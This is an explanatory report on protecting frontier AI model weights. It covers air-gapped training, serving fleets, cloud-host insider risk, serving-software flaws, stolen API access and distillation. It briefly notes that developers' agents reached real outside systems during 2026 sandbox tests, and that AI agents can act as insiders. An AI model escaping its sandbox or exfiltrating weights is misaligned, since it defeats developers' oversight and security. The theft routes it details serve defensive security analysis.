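# Does isolating AI training protect model weights that must later run on connected servers?

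## Training, inference and the case for an air gap

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. They make up nearly all of the model, so anyone who has the full file can run it without the developer's consent. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and both companies and governments worry about who might steal the weights. One proposed defense is to train such models behind an air gap, on machines with no network connection to the outside world. But a trained model has to be run to be useful, a step engineers call inference, and most of the machines that run models are on networks.

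### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model's weights are numbers arranged in large grids, or matrices. The model turns a text into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by one matrix after another, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the weights are stored or who owns them, so a copy gives the same probabilities as the original. Copying leaves the original in place, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

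A report on securing weights by RAND (2024), an American research organization, gave later work much of its vocabulary. RAND compared what it takes to produce a set of weights with what it takes to use a stolen set. Producing weights requires computing power, training data and research know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs much less. Running the model requires chips, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, meaning the plan of how the matrices connect. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers have to know it, it is short enough to memorize, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

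The developer's safeguards are lost when the weights are stolen. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that a thief can strip out the safety training that a developer adds before release. Nobody monitors how the stolen copy is used, either. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

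The size of model weights does favor the defender, since a frontier model's file runs to terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes weights as unusually defensible because nobody can memorize files that large and moving them out unnoticed is hard. Size does not protect the ideas behind a model, because, as Thiergart pointed out, an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code.

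### Two uses of the same file

Training changes the weights and inference only reads them. In a training step the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a loss function *L* scores how wrong they are. The software then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each one in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

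Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. During inference the weights stay fixed. The machine does the forward calculation, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips that do this kind of arithmetic in parallel, most of them graphics processors (GPUs). Training requires closer coordination between the chips. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes training clusters that have to scale to tens of thousands of accelerators. The chips must keep exchanging results so that they all work from the same weights, which produces heavy, bursty traffic between machines inside the cluster. Inference, if anything, makes heavier demands on memory, because the chips often have to reload the weights for each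 token, along with stored results from the earlier text. But a single copy of the model can run on far fewer chips than a training run uses, so an operator can run many copies in parallel.

The software also differs. Training uses libraries such as PyTorch, which build the network and compute the updates, and storage that can supply data in large batches and save the state of the run. A serving site must handle many small requests at once. It needs a gateway in front of the model to receive outside requests, route them to free machines, count tokens, limit how fast each customer may send requests, and filter inputs and outputs. Guo and Tomlinson regard this entry zone as more exposed than its equivalent in a scientific supercomputer. The model may also fetch documents from outside systems while it composes an answer, and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) exchange data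 with such systems as they work.

Training also involves outside traffic, mainly incoming data. Some developers also spread a training run over several sites. Microsoft, for example, links data centers with dedicated fiber to train one model across them, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can target such links. Still, unlike a public inference service, a training cluster at a single site can finish its work without responding to requests from unknown users.

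Training can manage with few outside connections, but it requires more trusted staff with access to the weights than inference does. The people who train and study a model constantly write new code to run on it, and some of them need to see the weights themselves. Inference needs hardly anyone to handle the weights, but many customers must be able to send text to the machine that holds them and get text back. RAND's benchmark for its third security level would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, and others called such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

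### From the training cluster to the customer

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer must protect a model: training, research, internal deployment (the developer's use of the model for its own work), public deployment through an application programming interface (API), and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model. A typical commercial model passes through at least the first four.

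During training, the model's weights are spread across the cluster's accelerators. Hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, snapshots from which the run can resume. Each contains a full set of the weights at that moment, so storage holds many near-copies of the model before training ends. Only the training software needs most of these checkpoints, but they tend to stay in storage after it no longer needs them. RAND lists forgotten checkpoints, backups and researchers' temporary copies among the ways a thief can bypass the main defenses, and cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through backups in a less secure environment.

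The finished weights then go to research and evaluation, where staff fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and test it for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who only asks questions and reads the answers doesn't need the weights file, but the machine running the model does. Researchers who study the model's inner workings often need the weights themselves, and RAND observed that popular software for this research and for debugging gives users full access to them. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, and that she expected developers to move them back into data centers.

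Internal deployment can start well before any public release. Employees use the model for coding and research, directly or through agents, and the machines that run it for them must hold a complete copy of its weights.

Public release adds customers, who likewise need only outputs. Every group of chips that serves them needs access to all the weights, so the number of copies grows with demand and with the number of sites. Ordinary serving software is also designed to use a network. According to Microsoft, a serving container (a packaged program) typically downloads the model's weights when it starts, and that download fails in an air-gapped cluster. Engineers have to build the weights into the package or place them on a private file share beforehand. If the developer also offers on-premises deployment, a copy goes to hardware held by another organization.

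### What an air gap stops

An air-gapped computer or network cannot connect to anything outside it by cable or radio. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that people carry data across by hand, usually on removable media such as USB drives.

An air gap closes both of the network paths a remote thief needs: one in, to take control of a machine that can read the weights, and one out, for the file. On a connected system, the path in is very hard to close. Capable states keep stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, and RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Copying the file out can be quick, since a terabyte takes less than 14 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. With an air gap, the attacker has to get a person or a device into the building, and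 the weights have to leave on something physical.

States have put malware on air-gapped networks many times. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that did so through USB devices over 15 years, all of them suspected state work. Nearly half started automatically when someone inserted the drive, and nearly half could carry commands in and responses out. Air-gapped networks also connect to the internet by accident. One expert told RAND that this happened about 300 times a year on secret networks that run automatic tests for leaks. An attacker can provoke such a lapse by breaking a vital service and waiting for a hurried technician to plug in a connected device.

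Researchers have also sent data out of isolated machines without a drive, using ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker or radio signals from its cables. These channels are slow, and many of RAND's experts thought it infeasible to leak a whole set of weights that way. But an encryption key is small enough to leak this way, and a thief who has it can decrypt a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere.

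An air gap alone does little against insiders, who already have access to the systems behind it. Employees can misuse that access or yield to bribery or threats, and Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents as potential insiders too. A rule about what may leave the room helps, and the large size of the weight file makes that rule easier to enforce. An air gap also doesn't protect against equipment that was compromised before the developer installed it. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with chips, cables, or cooling and power systems before they arrive. Guo and Tomlinson worry about firmware, the low-level software built into components, because malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. Other software can also be compromised before it crosses the gap. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component into pre-release versions of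 PyTorch, and a developer who had copied one of those versions across an air gap would have brought in the malicious component too.

### RAND's five levels

How much of this a developer needs to worry about depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level for each class.

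| Level | Attacker the level should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they rank highest |

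Each level has a list of measures and includes everything in the levels below it. RAND offers the lists as a way to calibrate effort against threat, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but diverged on the higher levels. Some considered the SL3 measures enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's wording for SL5 reflects this disagreement, with a system at that level one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. RAND did not think anyone could reach SL5 in 2024. A year later, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

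Full isolation becomes a general requirement at SL5. RAND expected training, and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, to take place on a completely isolated network, with data extracted only rarely and with several people's approval. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, also puts development, training and internal deployment behind an air gap. But RAND's summary of SL5 keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", which covers the public API, internal deployment and on-premises copies. For those uses RAND proposed tamperproof devices that would run the model and never release its weights, but it knew of no existing device that did this. One of the open problems Thiergart listed for SL5 is whether inference could continue at that level at all.

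An air gap around the training cluster protects only the copy of the weights inside it. The same weights also run on serving machines, which answer requests from a network. Critics of isolated training argue that a thief needs only one copy and has no reason to target the best-guarded one. In their view, the developer spends heavily to protect one copy while leaving others exposed, and a capable attacker will wait until the model goes into service.

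## How copies of the weights reach serving fleets

The critics' argument depends on how many other copies of the weights exist and who can access them, both of which follow from how a model server works.

### Inside a model server

A developer usually keeps the finished weights as encrypted files in a storage service, with a copy near each site that will run the model. A separate service holds the decryption key and releases it only to approved machines and accounts.

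When demand rises, scheduling software picks a group of free machines and starts the serving program on them. The program identifies itself to the key service, receives the key, pulls the files across the data center's network and decrypts them in the machines' main memory. It then copies the weights into the accelerators' memory.

A frontier model doesn't fit on one accelerator. Nvidia's GB300 systems have 288 gigabytes of memory per chip, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February document from the developer of the Claude models, puts the company's weights at several terabytes. The program therefore cuts the matrices up. Suppose the model has to multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix *W*, and four chips share the work. Each chip holds a quarter of the columns of *W* and computes its own part of the result:

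*xW* = [*xW*₁, *xW*₂, *xW*₃, *xW*₄]

The chips exchange their parts over fast links and move to the next matrix. Some programs also give different chips different layers of the model. Either way, a thief who could read one chip's memory would get only a slice of the weights. The loading software has the key to the whole file, which makes it a better target.

A replica is a group of chips that holds one full set of weights. A load balancer, the program that spreads the work, sends each incoming request to a replica with room for it. The replica handles many requests at once because one read of the weights from memory can serve them all. The weights stay in memory between requests until the operator changes the model or shuts the machine down.

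The weights are unencrypted in main memory while the program loads them, and in accelerator memory for as long as the replica runs. Some operators also keep a copy on a local disk, which may or may not be encrypted, so that a server can restart faster. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the processor, but the chip still has to do its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

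The serving program and its libraries, the accelerator driver, the operating system and the firmware can all access the weights. On rented machines, the cloud provider's hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among customers, often can too. A flaw in any of these may be enough to expose the weights. The people with access to the weights are the engineers who change the serving code or log in to the machines, the administrators who decide which accounts get the key, and, on rented hardware, some of the provider's staff.

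That list excludes customers and most people who use the model at work. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's second such report, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. For about two weeks the key let them use models that included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most restricted, but it gave them no access to the weights.

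Developers try to limit how many people can access the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic set out plans to end standing access (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval for temporary access, with only the permissions the job required. Researchers would get tools that let them work without opening the weights file. By February 2026, the company's risk report listed the approval requirement among its working controls, along with limits on outgoing data. Staff with privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour, and the system refused sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials were valid.

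Another control stops anyone from writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. According to the report, it works through "cloud-native policy enforcement", meaning the cloud provider's software applies the rule. This is a sensible defense against a careless employee or an outsider with a stolen password, but it offers much less protection against the provider itself.

### Counting the copies

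No public source gives the number of replicas of a frontier model, but a rough estimate is possible. Let *T* be the tokens the model handles in a day, *r* the tokens per second that one chip can process at full load, *u* the average share of that capacity in use, and *g* the number of chips in a replica. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the number of copies is

*N* = *T* / (86,400 · *r* · *u* · *g*)

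The inputs below are assumptions, some firmer than others.

- **Model size: 3 terabytes.** This fits Anthropic's description of its own weights, which gives no exact figure.
- **Memory per server: 20.7 terabytes.** That is a GB300 rack, in which 72 chips with 288 gigabytes each work as one machine.
- **Chips per replica: 24 or 72.** A replica also needs memory for the requests in progress. If that takes as much room as the weights, the total is 6 terabytes, or 21 chips. Rounding up to 24 puts three replicas in a rack. An operator might instead spread one replica over the whole rack.
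- **Tokens per day: 3 to 20 trillion.** This counts both the text that users send and the text that the model writes, for one popular model. It is a guess, since developers that publish token counts tend to give totals for all their models together.
- **Tokens per second per chip: 1,000 to 4,000.** This is also a guess. Chips read a prompt much faster than they write an answer, so the true figure depends heavily on what customers ask for, and on how large the model is.
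- **Average load: half of capacity.** Demand falls at night, and operators keep some machines in reserve.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Chips per replica | 72 | 24 | 24 |
| Tokens per second per chip, full load | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per day per replica | 12.4 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Copies in accelerator memory | about 240 | about 4,800 | about 19,000 |
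| Chips in use | about 17,000 | about 116,000 | about 463,000 |

The estimates range from a few hundred copies to nearly twenty thousand. The high case is unlikely, because few developers could give 463,000 of the newest chips to a single model. A model with few users, or one that only the developer's staff can use, might need a handful of replicas. Encrypted copies in storage add to these totals, perhaps by a few dozen if each region that serves the model keeps its own.

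Part of the range comes from how the operator arranges the chips. In the middle case, running each replica across a full rack would cut the number of copies from 4,800 to 1,600. That would do little for security, since the same number of chips would still hold unencrypted pieces of the model.

The raw count also overstates how many separate chances a thief has. Thousands of replicas in one provider's data centers run the same software under the same administrators, so an attacker can probably break into most of them or none. A different kind of target adds new chances, such as another cloud with its own staff and key service, or another type of chip with its own drivers. A second building also adds some for an attacker who needs to be physically present.

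### Where the copies are

Anthropic's February report listed Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its leading models at the time, on four services: Anthropic's own direct service and three run by cloud companies, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and a set of older models were on the same four. Versions that Anthropic or its customers had trained further for particular uses ran on Bedrock and the direct service. "Direct" describes who sells the service, and a developer can run such a service on rented machines.

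The inventory also lists Claude Gov, a version for national security work. It runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work inside an accredited network. Claude Gov was the most closely guarded service in the inventory, but its strongest model in February was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while commercial customers already had the more capable Opus 4.6.

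Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, each of which needs its own compiler, drivers and low-level code. Using several kinds of chip protects the company against shortages and lets it bargain over price, but it also gives more software access to the weights. OpenAI has also bought capacity from several providers, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google, by contrast, can serve its Gemini models from its own data centers on chips it designed.

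The three large clouds sell their services by region, meaning a cluster of data centers in one area, and they have regions in many countries. Claude is available in a wide range of these regions. This is only indirect evidence of where the weights are, because a provider can accept a request in one region and forward it to another. But providers have reason to run replicas in many places, because sending every request to a few sites would add delay and some customers require that their data stay in a particular country.

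The spread continued through 2026. According to a summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

The same summary shows why limits on who may use a model don't necessarily limit the number of copies. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its skill at hacking. It then released Claude Fable 5, which has identical weights, to the public with more extensive filters on what the model may answer. The filters are not part of the weights, so a thief who took the Fable 5 file would also have Mythos 5.

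### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts

In November 2025, a public argument began over whether a cloud company could take the weights from its own machines. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a post there, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. He argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies and had then placed its weights in the data centers of three corporations with an interest in those weights.

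Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, of May 2025, required models above a certain level of capability to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic called this the ASL-3 Security Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, which is Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the standard was in effect that month, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

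The policy covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs aimed specifically at Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks from zero-days. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those with standing access to systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's data center.

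Habryka argued that Claude's weights are probably in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, because Claude is available in so many regions. In his scenario, a senior executive at one of those companies could order a team to take them. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new replica started on a machine under its control. With unlimited physical access to a running server, it could then read the weights out of memory without much difficulty. He cited an Anthropic paper on protecting inference from the owner of the hardware, and noted that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centers. Corporate espionage teams were on the policy's list, so in his view Anthropic was in breach.

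He thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected because he thought a policy should be followed as written, though he did not call the hosting reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

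Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He found it natural to count people at partner companies as insiders and cited a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams for stealing from partners. At current capability levels, his main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought a cloud executive with a stolen model added little to that risk.

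Habryka answered that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to the systems, which a data center manager can have without being authorized to access the weights. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people with authorization and was not sure why the policy used the other wording.

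That concession matters because, if only authorized people count as sophisticated insiders, the standard does cover an unauthorized employee who can walk up to the machine. The question is then whether Anthropic is protected against that person. Karnofsky had the impression that it was, but he said that he didn't know all the details and that the judgment wasn't his to make. This is hard to reconcile with the answer Habryka attributed to Clinton, which was that the policy didn't need to cover the scenario at all.

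Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", and in the policy's record of changes it justified the exclusion by the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model. Neither suggests that Anthropic had other companies' staff in mind.

The technical side is less clear. Another commenter described Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath Amazon's rented machines. It is designed so that no Amazon employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed it and found no gap in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The Nitro review is good evidence that a lone administrator or technician couldn't read the data. It is weaker evidence about a company that sets out to defeat its own controls, with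 its own engineers and unlimited time, and it covers only Amazon. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence about the machines that run Claude.

### What the 2026 documents changed

Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole document in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, contains no list of attackers. The company says that it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and leaves the details to its risk reports. The policy no longer includes the 2025 clause on partners' data centers, but the officer in charge of it must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

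Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) now presents stronger security mainly as advice to the whole industry. It recommends protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace top experts in designing new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that on its own while competitors do less. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, noted that the company had also dropped its commitment to pause development, but found that it was not lowering any protection already in place.

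One of the policy's new recommendations bears directly on the cloud dispute. Where AI research itself is close to automated, it would not require companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but under one, a developer could host its model with a rival such as Google without counting that rival as an attacker.

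The current list appears only in the risk reports. The February report says that the protections aim to stop most non-state attackers, including those engaged in corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders, again defined by access to systems that process the weights, but doesn't say whether an insider can be another company's employee. The wording that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over is therefore almost unchanged. The August report keeps the same scope, according to ai.rud.is. It lists ten security controls and withholds caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in any given cloud.

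Both reports exclude nation-state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and in August Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. An air gap around training is mainly meant to keep out these attackers, but the standard for the serving copies does not cover them. Anthropic also expects stealing the weights to become a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model as it vets customers more closely and makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's answers.

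## How connected serving exposes a model

Attackers can get something valuable out of a connected model without stealing the weights file, though most of the other ways gain them much less. An outsider can break into the serving software, and an employee of the developer or its cloud host can misuse their position. Someone with a stolen key can use the model as a customer would, and a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

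| Route | What the attacker has afterwards | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through serving software | Control of a machine, and possibly the full weights | Repair the machine, but not recall a copy |
| Insider | The weights, a key that decrypts them, or technical secrets | Go to court, but not recall a copy |
| Stolen or misused access | Use of the model | Cancel the key |
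| Copying through outputs | A collection of answers, and a different model trained on them | Close the accounts, but not recall the answers |

### Flaws in the serving software

A serving program has to read whatever customers send, including text, images, sometimes video, and settings for the answer. It often does so on the same machines that hold the unencrypted weights. Many bugs in the program only crash it or garble an answer, but the dangerous ones let a customer's input run as code with the program's permissions, which include reading the weights.

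Security researchers found several bugs of this kind in 2025 and 2026. The cloud security firm Wiz found three in Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's free program for serving many types of model, and reported them to Nvidia on May 15, 2025. Together they allowed an attacker without a password to take full control of the server, and Wiz listed model theft among the consequences. Nvidia released the fix on August 4, 81 days after the report.

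The open-source program vLLM, one of the most popular servers for language models, had a comparable flaw (CVE-2026-22778) that let an outsider run code on servers whose models accept video. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.1 in January 2026 and published their warning in early February, so careful operators could update before the details were public. But every release from April 2025 until the fix contained the flaw.

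Operators usually run a serving program inside a container, which is supposed to be isolated from the rest of the machine. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processors. At a hacking contest in Berlin on May 17, 2025, Wiz showed that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, to take over the whole machine. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Nvidia announced the fix 59 days after the contest. An earlier flaw in the toolkit had also let containers escape, and Nvidia needed two attempts to fix it, in September 2024 and February 2025.

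Container escapes matter most on shared machines, where one customer's container may run beside another customer's model. Guo and Tomlinson list them among the risks of renting out AI hardware to several customers at once. A large developer that rents whole machines faces less risk from other customers, but an intruder who came in through the serving program could still escape the container and reach the rest of the machine.

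These three cases don't show that any frontier model was at risk. Leading developers write much of their own serving code and rarely publish which outside components they use. Researchers discovered the flaws, and no public evidence links any of them to the theft of a frontier model. Still, private serving code also has to process input from strangers, which carries the same risk, and far fewer outsiders can check it.

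A fix also protects only the operators who install it. On a large fleet, they have to restart the replicas in batches, and each replica must reload several terabytes of weights. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the average time between a flaw's publication and the first attack that uses it has fallen sharply since 2018, and AI now helps attackers find and use new flaws.

Guo and Tomlinson also worry about parts of the machine that the serving program never touches. Most servers have a small management processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely, whatever its operating system is doing. Researchers have found flaws in these processors that give outsiders full remote access. Accelerators may also leave the last customer's data readable by the next one if the operator doesn't clear their memory in between. With a frontier model, the next customer would get only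 one chip's slice of the weights, though a patient attacker might collect more.

Anthropic's list of security controls for August 2026, as summarized by ai.rud.is, includes two that would slow an intruder on a serving machine. One allows only approved programs to run, which helps less if the attacker's code runs inside the approved serving program. The other divides the network into segments, so that controlling a gateway doesn't give access to the machines behind it.

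Some products let an agent write and run programs to answer a customer's request. RAND's catalog of attack methods, which Nevo reprinted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes using a prompt to trigger code. Operators can run these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a machine that has no access to the weights. The sandbox has to restrict the model as well as the customer, because several developers' agents reached real outside systems during tests in 2026.

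### Insiders at the developer and the host

An insider may not need a software flaw to steal the weights. An engineer with approved access can read them directly, and an administrator may be able to grant that access to someone else. If two people must approve each request, a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. A technician at the cloud host may be able to physically handle the machine, which is why Habryka and Anthropic's staff argued over whether such people count as insiders.

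The best-documented theft by an employee of a leading AI company involved secrets other than weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024. Ding copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data center software to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to prosecutors, he evaded detection by pasting text from the files into a notes program and converting the notes to PDFs. That method works for design documents but could not move several terabytes of weights.

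Model weights have leaked through a customer's employee. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was one of the company's older models. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and didn't have to break into Mistral's systems because Mistral had given the customer the weights.

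Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, which can help a developer trace a leak but can't reverse it. Copies stayed in circulation, and people could run them without paying Mistral or following its terms. The leaked model was also much easier to move than a current frontier model. It had about 70 billion weights, stored in compressed form, and the largest version took up about 50 gigabytes, a sixtieth of the 3 terabytes assumed earlier for a frontier model.

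No comparable case involving a cloud company's staff has become public. But such a theft would probably be harder to detect than Mistral's leak, because a corporate or state thief would have good reason to keep the file private.

### Stolen and misused access

Most customers' programs reach a model with an API key, a long password sent with every request. The gateway checks the key, looks up which models the account may use and passes the request to the server, which returns text. No ordinary request makes the server return the weights, so someone who steals a key can use the model only until the developer cancels the key.

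The contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 had this kind of access. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The unauthorized route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not reach customer data or the company's core networks.

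The ninety-minute response was fast, but it came only after weeks of use that Anthropic's own monitoring had missed, on one of the models the company was trying hardest to restrict. The monitoring may have missed this use because the requests went through a vendor's environment instead of Anthropic's normal API.

Press accounts from April probably describe the same case, but they give a somewhat different mechanism. The Next Web reported that a group guessed the web address of Mythos Preview from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and benefited from a vendor's weaker controls. Tom's Hardware traced the group's knowledge to a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's attackers allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data after getting in through a compromise of LiteLLM, a tool many companies use to send requests to AI models. The guessed address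 and the flaw in the data collection platform could both have played a part in the same incident, but Anthropic has not publicly connected them.

If the press accounts are right, the failure was ordinary. Guo and Tomlinson say that weak authentication, poor inventories of a company's own APIs and bad configuration remain the main vulnerabilities of AI gateways. Restricting a model to trusted customers does little to protect it if a vendor's key also gives access to it and the only other barrier is an unpublished address.

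In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral showed how much an intruder could reach at Anthropic without touching the model. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that Cathedral's AI agents had found paths into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that they reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

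Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which also exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The company said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral contacted it, and that it shut off the access that day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

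Nobody took weights in either case. The Cathedral intrusion is some evidence that Anthropic separates its business systems from the machines that hold its models, but weaker evidence about how well those machines would withstand a direct attempt to steal the weights. Internal messages and IT records also help someone plan such an attempt, because they can reveal who approves access to the weights and how to impersonate a colleague convincingly.

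### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company that wants to copy a rival's model this way writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the rival's API and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to predict those answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the loss is

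*L* = −∑ₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gave that token a 1% chance, it adds about 4.6 to the loss, and if the student gave it 90%, only about 0.1. Training changes the student's weights to lower the total, with the same kind of update as any other training run.

When Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized distillation in 2015, they trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. A commercial API usually returns only the tokens the model picked. Each answer therefore gives the copier less information, but the copier can compensate by collecting more answers and by using prompts that draw out long, worked solutions.

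Developers reported large campaigns of this kind in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, according to Tom's Hardware. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

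Anthropic reported a bigger campaign in a letter to two US senators dated June 10. It accused people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to a story carried by Euronext. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known distillation attack against it (Quartz, 2026).

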